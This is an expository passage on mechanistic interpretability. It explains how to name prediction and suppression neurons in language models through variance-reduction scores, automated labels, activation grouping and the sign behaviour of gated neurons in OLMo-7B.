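Here $v$ is the list of numbers to explain, $y$ is 1 for tokens that have the property and 0 for the rest, and $\beta$ is the fraction that have it. The score is 1 if all the numbers within each group are identical, and 0 if the two groups have the same mean. Gurnee and colleagues point out that regression trees use the same measure to decide where to split a dataset. They first applied the tests to activations, with one number per position in a text, and then to logit effects, with one number per token in the vocabulary.

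Consider an invented vocabulary of ten tokens and a neuron that promotes years:

| Token | Logit effect | Year | Contains a digit | Leading space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1776" | 1.0 | yes | yes | no |
| "1945" | 1.2 | yes | yes | no |
| "2001" | 0.8 | yes | yes | no |
| "7" | 0.1 | no | yes | no |
| "42" | −0.1 | no | yes | no |
| "(" | −0.1 | no | no | no |
| "ing" | 0.1 | no | no | no |
| " the" | 0.0 | no | no | yes |
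| " dog" | 0.1 | no | no | yes |
| " Paris" | −0.1 | no | no | yes |

The ten effects have a variance of 0.224. The label "year" puts three tokens in one group, with a variance of 0.027, and seven in the other, with a variance of 0.009. Weighted by group size, these average 0.014, so the score is $1 - 0.014/0.224 = 0.94$. The label "contains a digit" adds "7" and "42" to the years. This group of five has a variance of 0.26, the weighted average rises to 0.134 and the score drops to 0.40. The label "leading space" scores 0.17, although it is unrelated to what the neuron does.

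In a vocabulary this small, 0.17 is close to chance. A random label scores $1/(V-1)$ on average, where $V$ is the number of tokens. That is 0.11 for ten tokens but only 0.00002 for 50,000, so trying several hundred labels on a real vocabulary is unlikely to produce a high score by luck. A label related to the right one is a bigger danger. If the labels tested did not include one for year tokens, "contains a digit" would score highest in this example, and the investigator would give the neuron the wrong name. The investigator can catch this by reading the tokens that have the property but no strong effect, here "7" and "42".

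The formula has an equivalent form that is easier to reason about. If $d$ is the difference between the two groups' mean effects, then

$$R = \frac{\beta(1-\beta)\,d^2}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

Squaring $d$ removes its sign, so a neuron that suppresses years gets the same score for "year" as one that promotes them. The investigator has to compare the group means to tell whether the neuron promotes or suppresses years.

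Even a perfect label can have a low score. In the earlier example, the neuron has an effect of 1 on 300 tokens out of 50,000 and random scatter on the rest. The label that picks out exactly those 300 scores only 0.37, because the scatter among the other 49,700 tokens accounts for the remaining variance. For a neuron that splits the vocabulary in half, with the same scatter, the correct label scores 0.96. Scores are therefore useful for comparing labels on one neuron, but not for comparing neurons.

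Making a label too narrow lowers its score about as much as making it too broad. A label that covers only half of the 300 tokens scores 0.19, and so does one that covers all of them plus 300 irrelevant ones. For small sets, the score is roughly the best possible score multiplied by the label's precision (the share of its tokens that the neuron acts on) and recall (the share of the neuron's tokens that it covers).

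### Examples from GPT-2 medium

Gurnee and colleagues show each of their clearest cases as two histograms of logit effects, one for tokens with the property and one for all other tokens. If the label fits, the two barely overlap. These cases include the neurons described earlier for years, open parentheses and leading spaces. The leading-space neuron's two histograms are both large and sit on opposite sides of zero. Another neuron suppresses the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which the year neuron promotes. Other late neurons act on second-person pronouns or single-digit numbers.

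Some names go further beyond the evidence than others. "Leading space" and "contains an open parenthesis" describe spelling, so they can be checked from the vocabulary alone. The parenthesis set is wider than its name may suggest, because GPT-2's vocabulary includes pieces of computer code such as "()". "Year" is an interpretation, because the test only checks that a token is a number in a certain range, and GPT-2 uses the same token for "1984" in "in 1984" and in "1984 people". The logit effect therefore can't distinguish a neuron for years from a neuron for four-digit numbers that happen to be common. Running the model on text can help distinguish them by showing whether the neuron fires before dates or before any number of that size.

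Rules also capture meaning poorly. A programmer can write a one-line test for capital letters, but not for "things people drink". When Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that fire on particular subjects, they used manually labelled topics and the source of each document instead, and they acknowledge that this leaves many interpretable neurons undiscovered.

### Labels written by a language model

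A language model can suggest labels that no one thought to write a rule for. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 texts that activated a neuron, marked with the activation at each token, and asked it for a short description. They scored the description by having a second model predict the activations from it and measuring how well the predictions matched the real ones. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) traces most later work on automatic neuron descriptions back to this method.

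OpenAI published descriptions for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2's largest version. Just over 1,000 scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. The descriptions cover only the text that makes a neuron fire. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops could be making a capital letter more likely or counting sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the descriptions by intervention as well as observation. Even the most confident ones had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal influence on the concepts in their descriptions.

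For prediction and suppression neurons, the more useful descriptions start from the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three kinds of evidence for the labelling model, GPT-4o mini:

- **Activating texts.** The model sees the passages on which the neuron fires most strongly, as in OpenAI's method.
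- **Projected tokens.** The model sees the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in the neuron's logit effect.
- **Changed tokens.** The researchers hold the neuron's activation at a high value while the model reads 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each. They average the change in every token's logit, and the labelling model sees the 20 tokens at each extreme.

The third method includes effects that pass through later layers, which the projection leaves out.

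They also tested the resulting labels in two ways. In the input test, another language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. The label passes if the first five produce the higher average activation, so a useless label would pass about half the time. In the output test, the researchers amplify the neuron while the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think", then do the same for two other randomly chosen neurons. A judge model then picks which of the three sets of texts matches the label. Guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

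On 2,560 feed-forward neurons from Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, labels from activating texts passed the input test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for labels from projected tokens and 74% for labels from changed tokens. The two output-based methods did better on the output test in all the models studied. Combining input and output evidence usually did best on both tests. But output scores in feed-forward layers reached only about 45% to 50%, compared with about 66% for the residual stream. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that each feed-forward layer changes the stream only gradually, which makes a single component harder to use for steering. They also describe the output test as fairly noisy, so a low score is weak evidence that a token label is wrong.

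A neuron's input label describes the contexts in which it fires, and its output label describes the tokens it acts on. Both can be correct and still differ. Researchers compared the two by hand for 100 sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B. These features are directions that a second network finds by learning to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few parts. The labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the output label was a more general version of the input label, and in another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. The researchers saw no clear relation in the remaining 13%. One feature fires on text about business and competition and promotes words about war. Neither label alone explains the feature, but together they suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". An investigator naming a neuron should therefore record both labels separately.

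The researchers in this study didn't distinguish between promoted and suppressed concepts, which seriously limits the usefulness of their output labels here. A label like "years" could belong to either kind of neuron. Later labelling prompts separate the two. The one in *Circuit Insights* (2025) has separate sections for the tokens that activate a neuron, those it promotes and those it suppresses. In its example, the neuron responds to "on", promotes "behalf" and suppresses "on" and "in". The prompt in *ADAG* (2026) lists possible continuations of real passages, each scored from −10 (strong suppression) to 10 (strong promotion). For groups of neurons, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* gives the labelling model up to 100 passages, each with the actual next token and the top three predictions before and after removing the group. The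 resulting description has a separate field for the effect of the removal.

Automatic scores can favour descriptions that miss a feature's role in predicting the next token. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating Interpretability with Agents*, checked 50 automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features by hand and rejected 19. In seven of those cases, the feature seemed to be about the next token, but the description was about the preceding text. For one such feature, a human wrote that it anticipates a next token related to applications. This human description scored 55% on a test of whether a language model could use it to pick out activating sentences, while the automatic description, which missed this role, scored 85.5%. The test uses only activations, so it doesn't measure whether a description gets the output right.

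The label also depends on which model generates it. Neuronpedia, an online database of neurons and features, lists two descriptions of the same neuron in GPT-2 Small, both produced with the same type of prompt. GPT-4 Turbo described the neuron as responding to names of people or places, while GPT-5's description mentions a specific basketball player and sequences of repeated numerals. A generated label is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. If the label describes a token set, an investigator can easily test it by turning it into a list of tokens and computing the variance-reduction score.

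### Grouping activations by the true next token

The name of the token set describes what happens when the neuron fires. To find out when it fires, the investigator runs the model on a large amount of ordinary text and records the neuron's activation at every position, along with the token that actually comes next. The investigator then splits the positions by whether that token belongs to the neuron's set and compares how often and how strongly the neuron fires in each group. The variance-reduction formula works here too, with the activations as $v$ and the next token's membership in the set as $y$.

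A prediction neuron that promotes years should fire mostly before years. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons also fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress, although one might expect them to fire where such a token would be wrong. For example, a neuron that lowers the probability of years is much more active just before "1970" than before most other tokens.

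This is not necessarily self-defeating, because years are rare. Suppose a year comes next at 0.5% of positions, and the neuron fires at 60% of those positions and at 2% of all others. In a million positions, it fires 3,000 times before a year and 19,900 times before something else. It is thirty times as likely to fire before a year as elsewhere, yet a year follows only 13% of the times it fires. The neuron could be firing where a year is plausible but usually wrong.

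Gurnee and colleagues similarly suggest that suppression neurons fire when it is "plausible but not certain" that the next token belongs to the set. Because GPT-2 also has several neurons of both kinds for the same set, they propose that the neurons' separate errors partly cancel, which would make the estimate better calibrated. In a calibrated model, tokens given a 13% probability turn up about 13% of the time.

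Lad and colleagues list other possible roles for the suppression neurons in a model's final layers: deleting features that earlier layers built, suppressing invalid tokens, or adjusting confidence. The activation data count against the invalid-token role, at least for neurons like the one for years. If that neuron served to rule out years where they are impossible, it should be mostly inactive before actual years. The other two roles remain possible. Lad and colleagues also note that suppression can sharpen or flatten a prediction. It makes the model more confident in its first choice when it lowers the runners-up, and less confident when it lowers the first choice itself.

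Another possible explanation is that the neuron is a mistake and lowers the probability of years when it shouldn't. Both explanations predict more firing before years, but they differ in whether the neuron makes the probabilities more accurate. In the example, if the model would give years 30% without the neuron at the positions where it fires, subtracting 1 from their logits lowers the probability to about 14%, very close to the true rate of 13%. If the model would give years 13% without the neuron, the same subtraction lowers the probability to about 5%, which makes the prediction worse.

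The standard training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true next token. In the first case, the neuron raises this loss by 0.79 when the next token is a year and lowers it by 0.21 otherwise. The next token is not a year 87% of the time, so the average loss falls by about 0.08. The neuron can therefore be useful on average while worsening predictions at the positions where it is most likely to fire.

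Training also gives a more exact criterion. Take a neuron in the last layer that lowers the logit of every token in a set $S$ by $c\,a/s$, where $a$ is its activation, $s$ is the normalisation scale and $c$ is the strength of its effect. Let $p_S$ be the model's final probability for the set, and let $y_S$ be 1 if the next token belongs to the set and 0 otherwise. If we hold $s$ fixed, the derivative of the average loss with respect to $c$ is the average of $(a/s)(y_S - p_S)$. Training adjusts $c$ along with all the other weights, so at a minimum of the loss

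$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{a}{s}\,(p_S - y_S)\right] = 0$$

The set's average predicted probability should equal its actual frequency across the positions where the neuron fires, with each position weighted by how strongly the neuron fires there. If the predictions are clearly too low at those positions, the neuron is suppressing the set too much and the model is miscalibrated. Small gaps are expected, because training also penalises large weights and never quite reaches a minimum. Text unlike the training data can produce larger gaps.

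Passing this test doesn't confirm that the neuron responds to uncertainty, because the equation should hold for any well-trained neuron with this kind of effect. To check that, the investigator computes the set's probability at each position without the neuron's contribution, groups the positions by that probability and plots the average activation in each group. If the neuron fires when the set is plausible but uncertain, activation should be low where years have almost no chance, high in the middle and low again where a year is nearly certain. If activation keeps rising up to near certainty, the neuron is tracking the evidence for a year, regardless of uncertainty. If activation is about the same everywhere, the neuron is probably correcting a general tendency to predict too many years.

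Grouping positions by the true next token can't separate these patterns, because it mixes positions where a year was almost certain with positions where it was one option among many. Gurnee and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that the neuron fires when a year is plausible, but the claim that the year is also not certain remains a conjecture, which is how they present it.

### Neurons that suppress the token just read

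A different kind of suppression neuron can look almost the same in a list of logit effects. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They used three rules to find neurons that detect particular tokens. First, five or fewer tokens must account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations. Second, a token counts as detected only if the neuron fires at least 95% of the time the token is present. Third, the detected tokens must together account for at least 95% of the neuron's activations. The neurons that pass fire when one of a few tokens is present, whatever came before. The largest model has 5,351 of them in the first half of its layers, and most respond to variants of a single word, such as "weather", "Weather" and the same words with a leading space.

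When tokens were ranked by these neurons' logit effects, plausible continuations were at the top and the word that had made the neuron fire was at the bottom. For example, the neuron for "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions", while a neuron for "school" promotes "girl", "boy" and "district" and suppresses almost every form of "school". Among OPT's token-detecting neurons, over 80% have output weights that point away from the tokens they detect, though those tokens aren't always at the very bottom of the ranking.

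Voita and colleagues interpret this as the model removing information about the current token to make room for the next one. OPT, like GPT-2, uses the same vectors for input and output, so unless something removes the current token's vector from the residual stream, it directly raises that token's logit. Words rarely repeat immediately, so the model has to counteract this increase. These neurons show that it removes the vector directly, as well as outweighing it with later updates, which was the earlier explanation.

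This differs from suppressing years that might come next. The "weather" neuron fires because the current token is "weather", whether or not another "weather" is likely to follow. The year neuron fires according to how the text might continue, and the years in its set need not have appeared in the text. The two kinds of neuron also tend to be in different layers. Voita and colleagues found the token detectors in the first half of the network, whereas suppression neurons in GPT-2 medium are concentrated in the last few layers.

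Logit effects alone don't distinguish the two neurons, because both have a coherent group of tokens at the bottom of the list. The investigator can also group the activations by current token and, separately, by next token. A token detector fires at nearly every position where the current token is in its set, and once the current token is known, its activation has little to do with the next token. Sets whose tokens cluster in text can confuse this comparison. For example, years often follow other years in tables and date ranges, so a neuron that responds to the current year will also fire more often before a year. Leaving out positions where both tokens are years removes this overlap.

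### How names go wrong

**Reading only the strongest examples.** Neuron viewers often show the 20 or so passages with the highest activations. A neuron that fires on 2% of 100 million tokens fires two million times, so the top 20 are only 0.001% of its activations. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that the strongest activations often suggest a clean pattern, while the lower ranges, which make up more than 98% of the total, look different and much noisier. Their evidence is from sparse autoencoder features, but the same arithmetic applies to neurons.

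Avrahamy and colleagues described 150 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct by applying ROTATE to each neuron's input weights and combining the descriptions of the resulting parts. They compared these with OpenAI-style descriptions based on top activations. They gave a judge model a passage that activated the neuron, and the judge chose the description that better explained the activation. The weight-based descriptions had their largest lead on passages ranked 100 to 500 by activation, where they won 63% to 69% of the comparisons. Even rank 500 is near the top of a collection of two million tokens, so the comparison doesn't cover the weak activations that make up most of a neuron's activity.

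Sampling passages evenly from the whole range of activations, including zero, gives a fairer picture of when the neuron fires. The passages with zero activation are needed to find contexts that fit the label but don't activate the neuron. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open labelling tools, warns that OpenAI's scoring method is biased towards recall, so a description that is too broad can still score highly. For example, a description might cover every "stop" when the neuron fires on the word only in certain contexts.

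**A label can fit the top tokens and miss the rest.** Suppose the 20 tokens at the top of a neuron's list are all twentieth-century years, but the neuron acts equally on 300 years. The label "twentieth-century years" fits all 20 tokens but covers only 100 of the 300, so its recall is a third and its variance-reduction score is about 0.12, whereas the right label would score 0.37. The order within the top 20 may reflect only small differences between nearly equal effects. Labelling models also have trouble with spelling. Parkhamchuk and Payne describe a feature for tokens ending in "u" that the automatic description called "short substrings".

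Plotting the logit effects of the labelled tokens separately from those of all other tokens, as Gurnee and colleagues did, exposes labels that are too broad or too narrow. A label is too broad if it covers tokens with effects near zero. If tokens outside the label have effects far from zero, the label is too narrow or the neuron also acts on something else.

**A neuron may have several unrelated sets.** Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, had language models break each neuron's description into single conditions and cluster those with similar meanings. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 distinct concepts per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, but 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These are rough estimates because they depend on the clustering and on how the language model worded its first description.

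These are also counts of a neuron's triggers, which can differ from the number of token sets it acts on. A neuron that promotes years might fire in citations, copyright notices and biographies. That would count as three input concepts, but the neuron's output would need only one name. Avrahamy and colleagues' experiments show how one neuron can have separate triggers. They matched each of a neuron's 1,000 most activating passages to the part of its input weights that fitted it best. Removing one part brought activation close to zero on the passages matched to it and left activation on the others almost unchanged.

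To look for a second token set on the output side, the investigator can continue the regression-tree procedure by setting aside the tokens that the first label covers and scoring all the labels again on the rest. If "weekday" then scores high for a neuron already labelled "year", the neuron acts on both sets. To check whether both effects matter, the investigator can group the neuron's activations on text by the true next token. If the activations are high before years but no higher than usual before weekdays, the effect on weekdays would mostly occur where a weekday was very unlikely to come next, and it would barely change the prediction.

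## Promotion or suppression in gated neurons

Gurnee and colleagues could use the sign of the skew to tell prediction neurons from suppression neurons in GPT-2 because its activation function never returns a value below about −0.17, so a neuron that fires strongly always adds its output weights. Llama, OLMo and Gemma have gated neurons, which can also have large negative activations and then subtract their output weights. A gated neuron whose output weights point away from "again" looks like a suppression neuron, but it makes "again" more likely whenever its activation is negative.

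### Two readings of the stream

A gated neuron has three weight vectors. Its gate weights and its input weights each take a reading of the normalised residual stream $x$, and the two readings together determine how much of the output weights the neuron adds:

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

Llama and OLMo use Swish, and Gemma uses GELU, which has a similar shape. Swish returns large positive readings almost unchanged (3.93 for a reading of 4) and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. Its lowest value is about −0.28, at a reading of −1.28. The input reading doesn't pass through such a function, so it can be large with either sign.

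Suppose a neuron has a logit effect of −0.5 on every form of "again", and the scale of the final normalisation is 6. Each combination of signs then has a different result:

| Gate reading | Swish | Input reading | Activation | Change in the logits of "again" | Odds of "again" multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.93 | 3 | 11.8 | −0.98 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 3.93 | −3 | −11.8 | +0.98 | 2.67 |
| −1.3 | −0.28 | 3 | −0.84 | +0.07 | 1.07 |
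| −1.3 | −0.28 | −3 | 0.84 | −0.07 | 0.93 |

When the gate reading is positive, the sign of the input reading determines whether the neuron promotes or suppresses its candidate tokens. When the gate reading is slightly negative, each sign has the opposite effect. An input reading of 3, which made "again" much less likely when the gate reading was positive, now makes it a little more likely.

The sign of a gated neuron's output weights is also a matter of convention. Reversing the signs of both its input and output weights doesn't change the neuron's behavior, because the two minus signs cancel, but it flips the sign of its logit effect's skew. Two neurons that behave identically could therefore get opposite labels from their skew. Gerstner and Schütze's published values for one OLMo-7B neuron show this kind of reversal. In 2025, they listed its extreme activations as 5.12 and −3.48. Their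 *GLUScope* (2026), which presents a tool for viewing gated neurons, lists them as −5.12 and 3.48 because the later version of the weights has both signs reversed.

### Three cosines and six classes

In their 2025 study, Gerstner and Schütze compare what each neuron reads with what it writes by computing the cosines between its gate and input weights, gate and output weights, and input and output weights. They sort neurons by the last two cosines, treating a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5. The reversal just described flips the sign of the gate-output cosine but not that of the input-output cosine, so only the size of the gate-output cosine counts.

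| Class | Input-output cosine | Size of gate-output cosine | What the neuron does when its gate is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | strengthens the direction that both readings detect |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | strengthens what the input weights detect, if a separate gate condition holds |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | weakens the direction that both readings detect |
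| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | weakens what the input weights detect, if a separate gate condition holds |
| Proportional change | in between | above 0.5 | adds or subtracts the gate's direction, depending on the input reading |
| Orthogonal output | in between | below 0.5 | writes in a direction that neither reading detects |

For example, a conditional enrichment neuron might have input and output weights for "review" and a gate that opens when a verb is likely to come next. If the stream already points towards "review", the neuron adds more of it. If the stream points away from "review", the input reading is negative and the neuron pushes "review" down further. A proportional change neuron could reverse these roles. Its gate would detect "review", and the expectation of a verb would determine whether it added or subtracted "review".

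If the vectors line up perfectly, the gate-input cosine follows from the other two. Real neurons don't always follow this pattern, and Gerstner and Schütze call a neuron atypical when its gate-input cosine is on the unexpected side of 0.5 for its class. The other cosines are rarely close to 1 either, so an "enrichment" neuron can read "Ireland" and write the related "Dublin".

The calculation takes less than a minute per model and covers every neuron. In Llama-3.2-3B, one of 12 models tested, a quarter of the neurons write along a direction they also read. More than 80% of those are conditional enrichment neurons.

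A neuron's class doesn't determine whether it promotes or suppresses a token set, as the "review" example shows. To find out which it does, the researchers also looked at activations.

### Six neurons in OLMo-7B

Gerstner and Schütze chose one neuron with very high kurtosis from each class and found the passages that activated it most strongly in 20 million tokens of OLMo's training text. In their numbering, 28.4737 is neuron 4737 in layer 28, and layers run from 0 to 31.

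| Neuron | Token set | Class | Gate-input cosine | Gate-output cosine | Input-output cosine | Strongest positive activation | Strongest negative activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | "review" | enrichment | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 13.75 | −2.25 |
| 28.9766 | "well" | conditional enrichment | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 18.63 | −3.66 |
| 29.10900 | "these" | conditional depletion | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.58 | 12.79 | −2.18 |
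| 29.4180 | "there" | orthogonal output | −0.03 | −0.41 | 0.07 | 14.41 | −2.31 |
| 30.10972 | "when" | proportional change | −0.45 | 0.58 | −0.42 | 2.67 | −6.14 |
| 31.9634 | "again" | depletion | −0.72 | 0.72 | −0.85 | 5.12 | −3.48 |

The first four neurons have output weights that point towards their token set, and their strongest activations are positive, so these activations promote the set.

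The "review" and "well" neurons both reinforce a prediction that is already forming. The "review" neuron reads "review" with both its gate and its input weights and writes more of it. It fires most strongly on the line break after a description of an e-book, just before the word "Reviews". The "well" neuron works in much the same way and fires most strongly on "Oh" in a passage that continues ", well".

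The "these" neuron promotes a word that the stream doesn't yet predict. Both of its readings are positive when "these" is absent and words like "today" and "nowadays" are present. The neuron then writes "these", presumably because of the phrase "these days". It activates most strongly after a remark that social media tools "come and go at the drop of a hat", where the next token was a full stop but "these days" would have fitted. Although this neuron belongs to a depletion class, it promotes its token set because the direction it depletes is "not these".

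The "there" neuron reads "here" and related words and writes "there". Its activation peaks in the phrase "here or there", just before "there". The name "orthogonal output" fits this neuron rather loosely, because the cosine similarity between its gate and output weights is −0.41, which is 26 times the typical magnitude for unrelated directions in OLMo-7B's residual stream.

Classifying the "when" neuron by its skew would mislabel it as a suppression neuron, because its output weights point away from "when". Its gate opens if the stream lacks "when", and its input reading is negative if the stream contains time-related words such as "timing" or "dates". The activation is then negative, which reverses the effect of the output weights and makes "when" more likely. If time-related words are absent too, the activation is positive and the neuron suppresses "when". The strongest negative activation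 is more than twice the size of the strongest positive one. The top example is the odd phrase "puts you on multiple webpages at", followed by "as soon as". Gerstner and Schütze suspect that a program had paraphrased "at once", and that OLMo had also seen a version with "at when".

The "again" neuron is the hardest to describe. Its output and gate weights point away from "again", while its input weights point towards it. A strong positive activation therefore requires the residual stream to contain evidence both for and against "again". The neuron's strongest activation is positive, even though the weights make this seem unlikely. It often activates positively on punctuation before "Meanwhile" or "instead", which suppresses "again". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that it may be removing "again" where a similar adverb belongs. The strongest negative activations have no obvious connection with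 "again".

Some weaker negative activations promote a token that is already present in the stream. On the word "once", where "again" is a plausible next token, the gate reading is slightly negative and the input reading is positive, both because "again" is already present in the stream. The neuron then makes "again" more likely, as in the third row of the first table.

*GLUScope* reports that the "again" neuron's gate is open at 67.7% of positions, where the neuron suppresses "again". At another 17.3%, the gate reading is negative and the neuron promotes "again". The strongest of these promoting activations occur where "again" is correct or at least plausible. None exceeds 1.58 in size, so a viewer that showed only the neuron's largest positive and negative activations would miss them. The tool therefore stores the top 16 examples for each of the four sign combinations.

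This neuron suppresses "again" at more positions than it promotes it, but the rare, weak promotion may have more influence on OLMo's output than the common, strong suppression. With the numbers from the first table, a strong push down only takes "again" from 0.01% to 0.004%, where it was already very unlikely, while a weak push up can take it from 30% to 31.5%. An investigator who wants a single label should measure the change in probability at positions where the set is plausible, instead of counting how often the neuron pushes up or down.

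### Two perpendicular readings can check for one concept

The gate and input weights of the "there" neuron are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.03, but both respond to words like "here". Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and explain it with a two-dimensional example, in which the gate weights are (1, 0), the input weights are (0, 1) and the direction for the concept is (1, 1). The two weight vectors are perpendicular, but the concept lies between them and has a cosine of about 0.71 with each, so both can detect it well.

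Double-checking makes the neuron more precise. If both sets of weights were (1, 0), the neuron would fire for any stream with a positive first entry, which is half the plane. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), both entries have to be positive, which leaves a quarter of the plane (ignoring the small dip in Swish). For example, the neuron with identical sets of weights has an activation of 8.6 for both (3, 3) and (3, −3), while the double-checking neuron has an activation of 8.6 for the first stream and −8.6 for the second.

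A failed second check reverses the neuron's output rather than turning it off. A double-checking neuron that promotes "there" suppresses it when the gate is open and the input reading is negative. The reversal may be useful if a half-match is evidence against the concept, or it may be a side effect that other neurons have to correct.

Most neurons in the 12 models have nearly perpendicular gate and input weights. One possible reason is that they double check for a single concept, but perpendicular weights can also detect two unrelated things, as in the example of "review" and an expected verb.

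### A provisional sign from the weights

To label thousands of neurons without reading their activations, Gerstner and Schütze multiply the skew of the logit effect by the gate-input cosine. They label a neuron as prediction if the product is positive and as suppression if it is negative. When the gate and input weights point in similar directions, their readings usually have the same sign, which makes the activation positive. When the weights point in opposite directions, the input reading is usually negative while the gate is open, which makes the activation negative. The product also has the advantage of staying the same if the input and output weights are both reversed, because both of its factors change sign.

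Gerstner and Schütze's distrust of this rule is justified. If the residual stream pointed in all directions equally often, two readings whose weights have cosine $\rho$ would agree in sign with probability

$$1 - \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}$$

This is only two thirds for a cosine of 0.5. For the "there" neuron it is 49%, so the sign of its cosine predicts about as well as chance. Since most gate-input cosines are close to zero, the rule is weak for most neurons even under this generous assumption.

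In reality, the stream favours some directions over others. If its average already gives a neuron a large positive input reading, the activation will usually be positive when the gate is open, whatever the cosine. Something like this probably happens with the "again" neuron. Its cosine of −0.72 implies that it should raise "again" at about 75% of the positions where its gate is open, but according to the counts in *GLUScope*, it lowers "again" at 82% or more of them.

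The rule correctly labels four of the six neurons ("review", "well", "these" and "when"), judged by their strongest activations. It labels the "again" neuron as prediction, although that neuron's strongest and most common activations both suppress "again". It labels the "there" neuron as suppression, although that neuron's strongest activation promotes "there" and is six times as large as any in the other direction. Six hand-picked cases can't give a reliable error rate, but one of the two errors is for a neuron with a large cosine, where the rule should work best.

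*What Survives the Reset* (2026) provides some support for the underlying idea. It found that, in the first feed-forward layer of one model, neurons with a higher gate-input cosine had a higher mean activation. However, prediction and suppression neurons are mostly in the last layers, and a mean can be positive even if most activations are negative.

### How the classes relate to prediction and suppression

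Gerstner and Schütze also cross-tabulate their six classes with the prediction and suppression labels in OLMo-7B. The table below combines the typical and atypical members of each class.

| Class | All neurons | Labelled prediction | Labelled suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 260 | 21 | 0 |
| Conditional enrichment | 122,347 | 62 | 0 |
| Depletion | 847 | 187 | 0 |
| Conditional depletion | 12,483 | 87 | 1 |
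| Proportional change | 23,942 | 136 | 206 |
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 826 | 203 |

About 60% of the prediction and suppression neurons are in the orthogonal output class, which is unsurprising because it is the largest. Depletion neurons are rare, but 22% of them are labeled as prediction or suppression neurons, compared with about 0.5% of all neurons. Conditional enrichment neurons, the second-largest group, almost never have either label.

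The combined totals depend only on kurtosis and the cosines, so the sign problem doesn't affect them. The split between the last two columns is much less certain. It suggests that depletion neurons never suppress a token set, but the "again" neuron is one of the 187 depletion neurons that count as prediction neurons. The "there" neuron, which Gerstner and Schütze picked as the clearest suppression neuron in the model, is one of the 203 orthogonal output neurons that count as suppression neurons.

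The count of zero suppression neurons among depletion neurons can be interpreted reliably for the 243 typical ones. Within this group, the label "prediction" means that the gate weights point away from the token set. A neuron that detected a set of tokens with its gate and then removed them would be labeled "suppression", and none of the 243 are. This is the simplest way to build a suppression neuron, but OLMo-7B doesn't seem to use it for any small set of tokens that passes the kurtosis cutoff.

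### The contrast with GPT-2

In all 12 gated models, the median input-output cosine is positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. Depletion neurons are mostly in the last few layers, and conditional depletion neurons are in the middle to late layers of the models that have them. GPT-2 has the opposite arrangement. Gerstner and Schütze point out that the neurons in Gurnee and colleagues' data that would count as depletion neurons are mostly in earlier layers. The neurons in OPT that suppress the word just read are also in the first half of the network, but Voita and colleagues found those by their activations, so they may not meet the cosine criterion. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models are structured quite differently inside from older ones.

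That conclusion may be too strong, because a gated neuron can behave differently from what its weights suggest. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) measures how each neuron's activation responds to small changes in the residual stream, averaged over real text. A neuron opposes what it reads if a small push along its output weights makes it write less in that direction. In the first layer of OLMo-1B, about 0.5% of neurons oppose what they read when classified by their input and output weights, compared with about 99.5% when classified by their measured responses.

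The difference comes from negative gate readings. At most positions these gates are closed, which puts Swish in its negative range and reverses the effect of the input reading. A neuron whose weights suggest it is an enrichment neuron then slightly weakens what it detects. In the early layers, agreement between the weights and the responses fell from 80% after 4 billion training tokens to 17% at the end of training, as more gates became closed at most positions. When Oh and colleagues excluded contributions from positions with negative gate readings, agreement rose to at least 90% in every gated model they tested. In the small ungated models they trained for comparison, agreement was above 99% from the start.

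OLMo-1B's early neurons therefore do oppose what they read, much as GPT-2's do, and part of the contrast may exist only in the weights. The evidence on GPT-2 is not entirely clear either. Oh and colleagues found that in the smallest version of GPT-2, the share of neurons whose input and output weights point in opposing directions rises with depth. They count any neuron with a negative cosine, whereas a depletion neuron needs a cosine below −0.5, so the two findings can both be true.

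The disagreement matters less for prediction and suppression neurons. In the last two layers of OLMo-1B, the weights and the responses give about the same share of opposing neurons. The classes are probably more reliable there than in the early layers, where most of the enrichment neurons are.

### Evidence from interventions

Gerstner and Schütze ran no ablations in their 2025 study. They left them for future work, to test whether conditional enrichment neurons build up the model's representation of a concept and whether depletion neurons clean up the residual stream before the final prediction. They describe their interpretations of the six neurons as possible ones and acknowledge that they chose neurons they expected to be interpretable. Gerstner and three co-authors returned to the subject in *Weakening Neurons* (2026), which Oh and colleagues describe as sorting gated neurons into strengthening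 and weakening ones.

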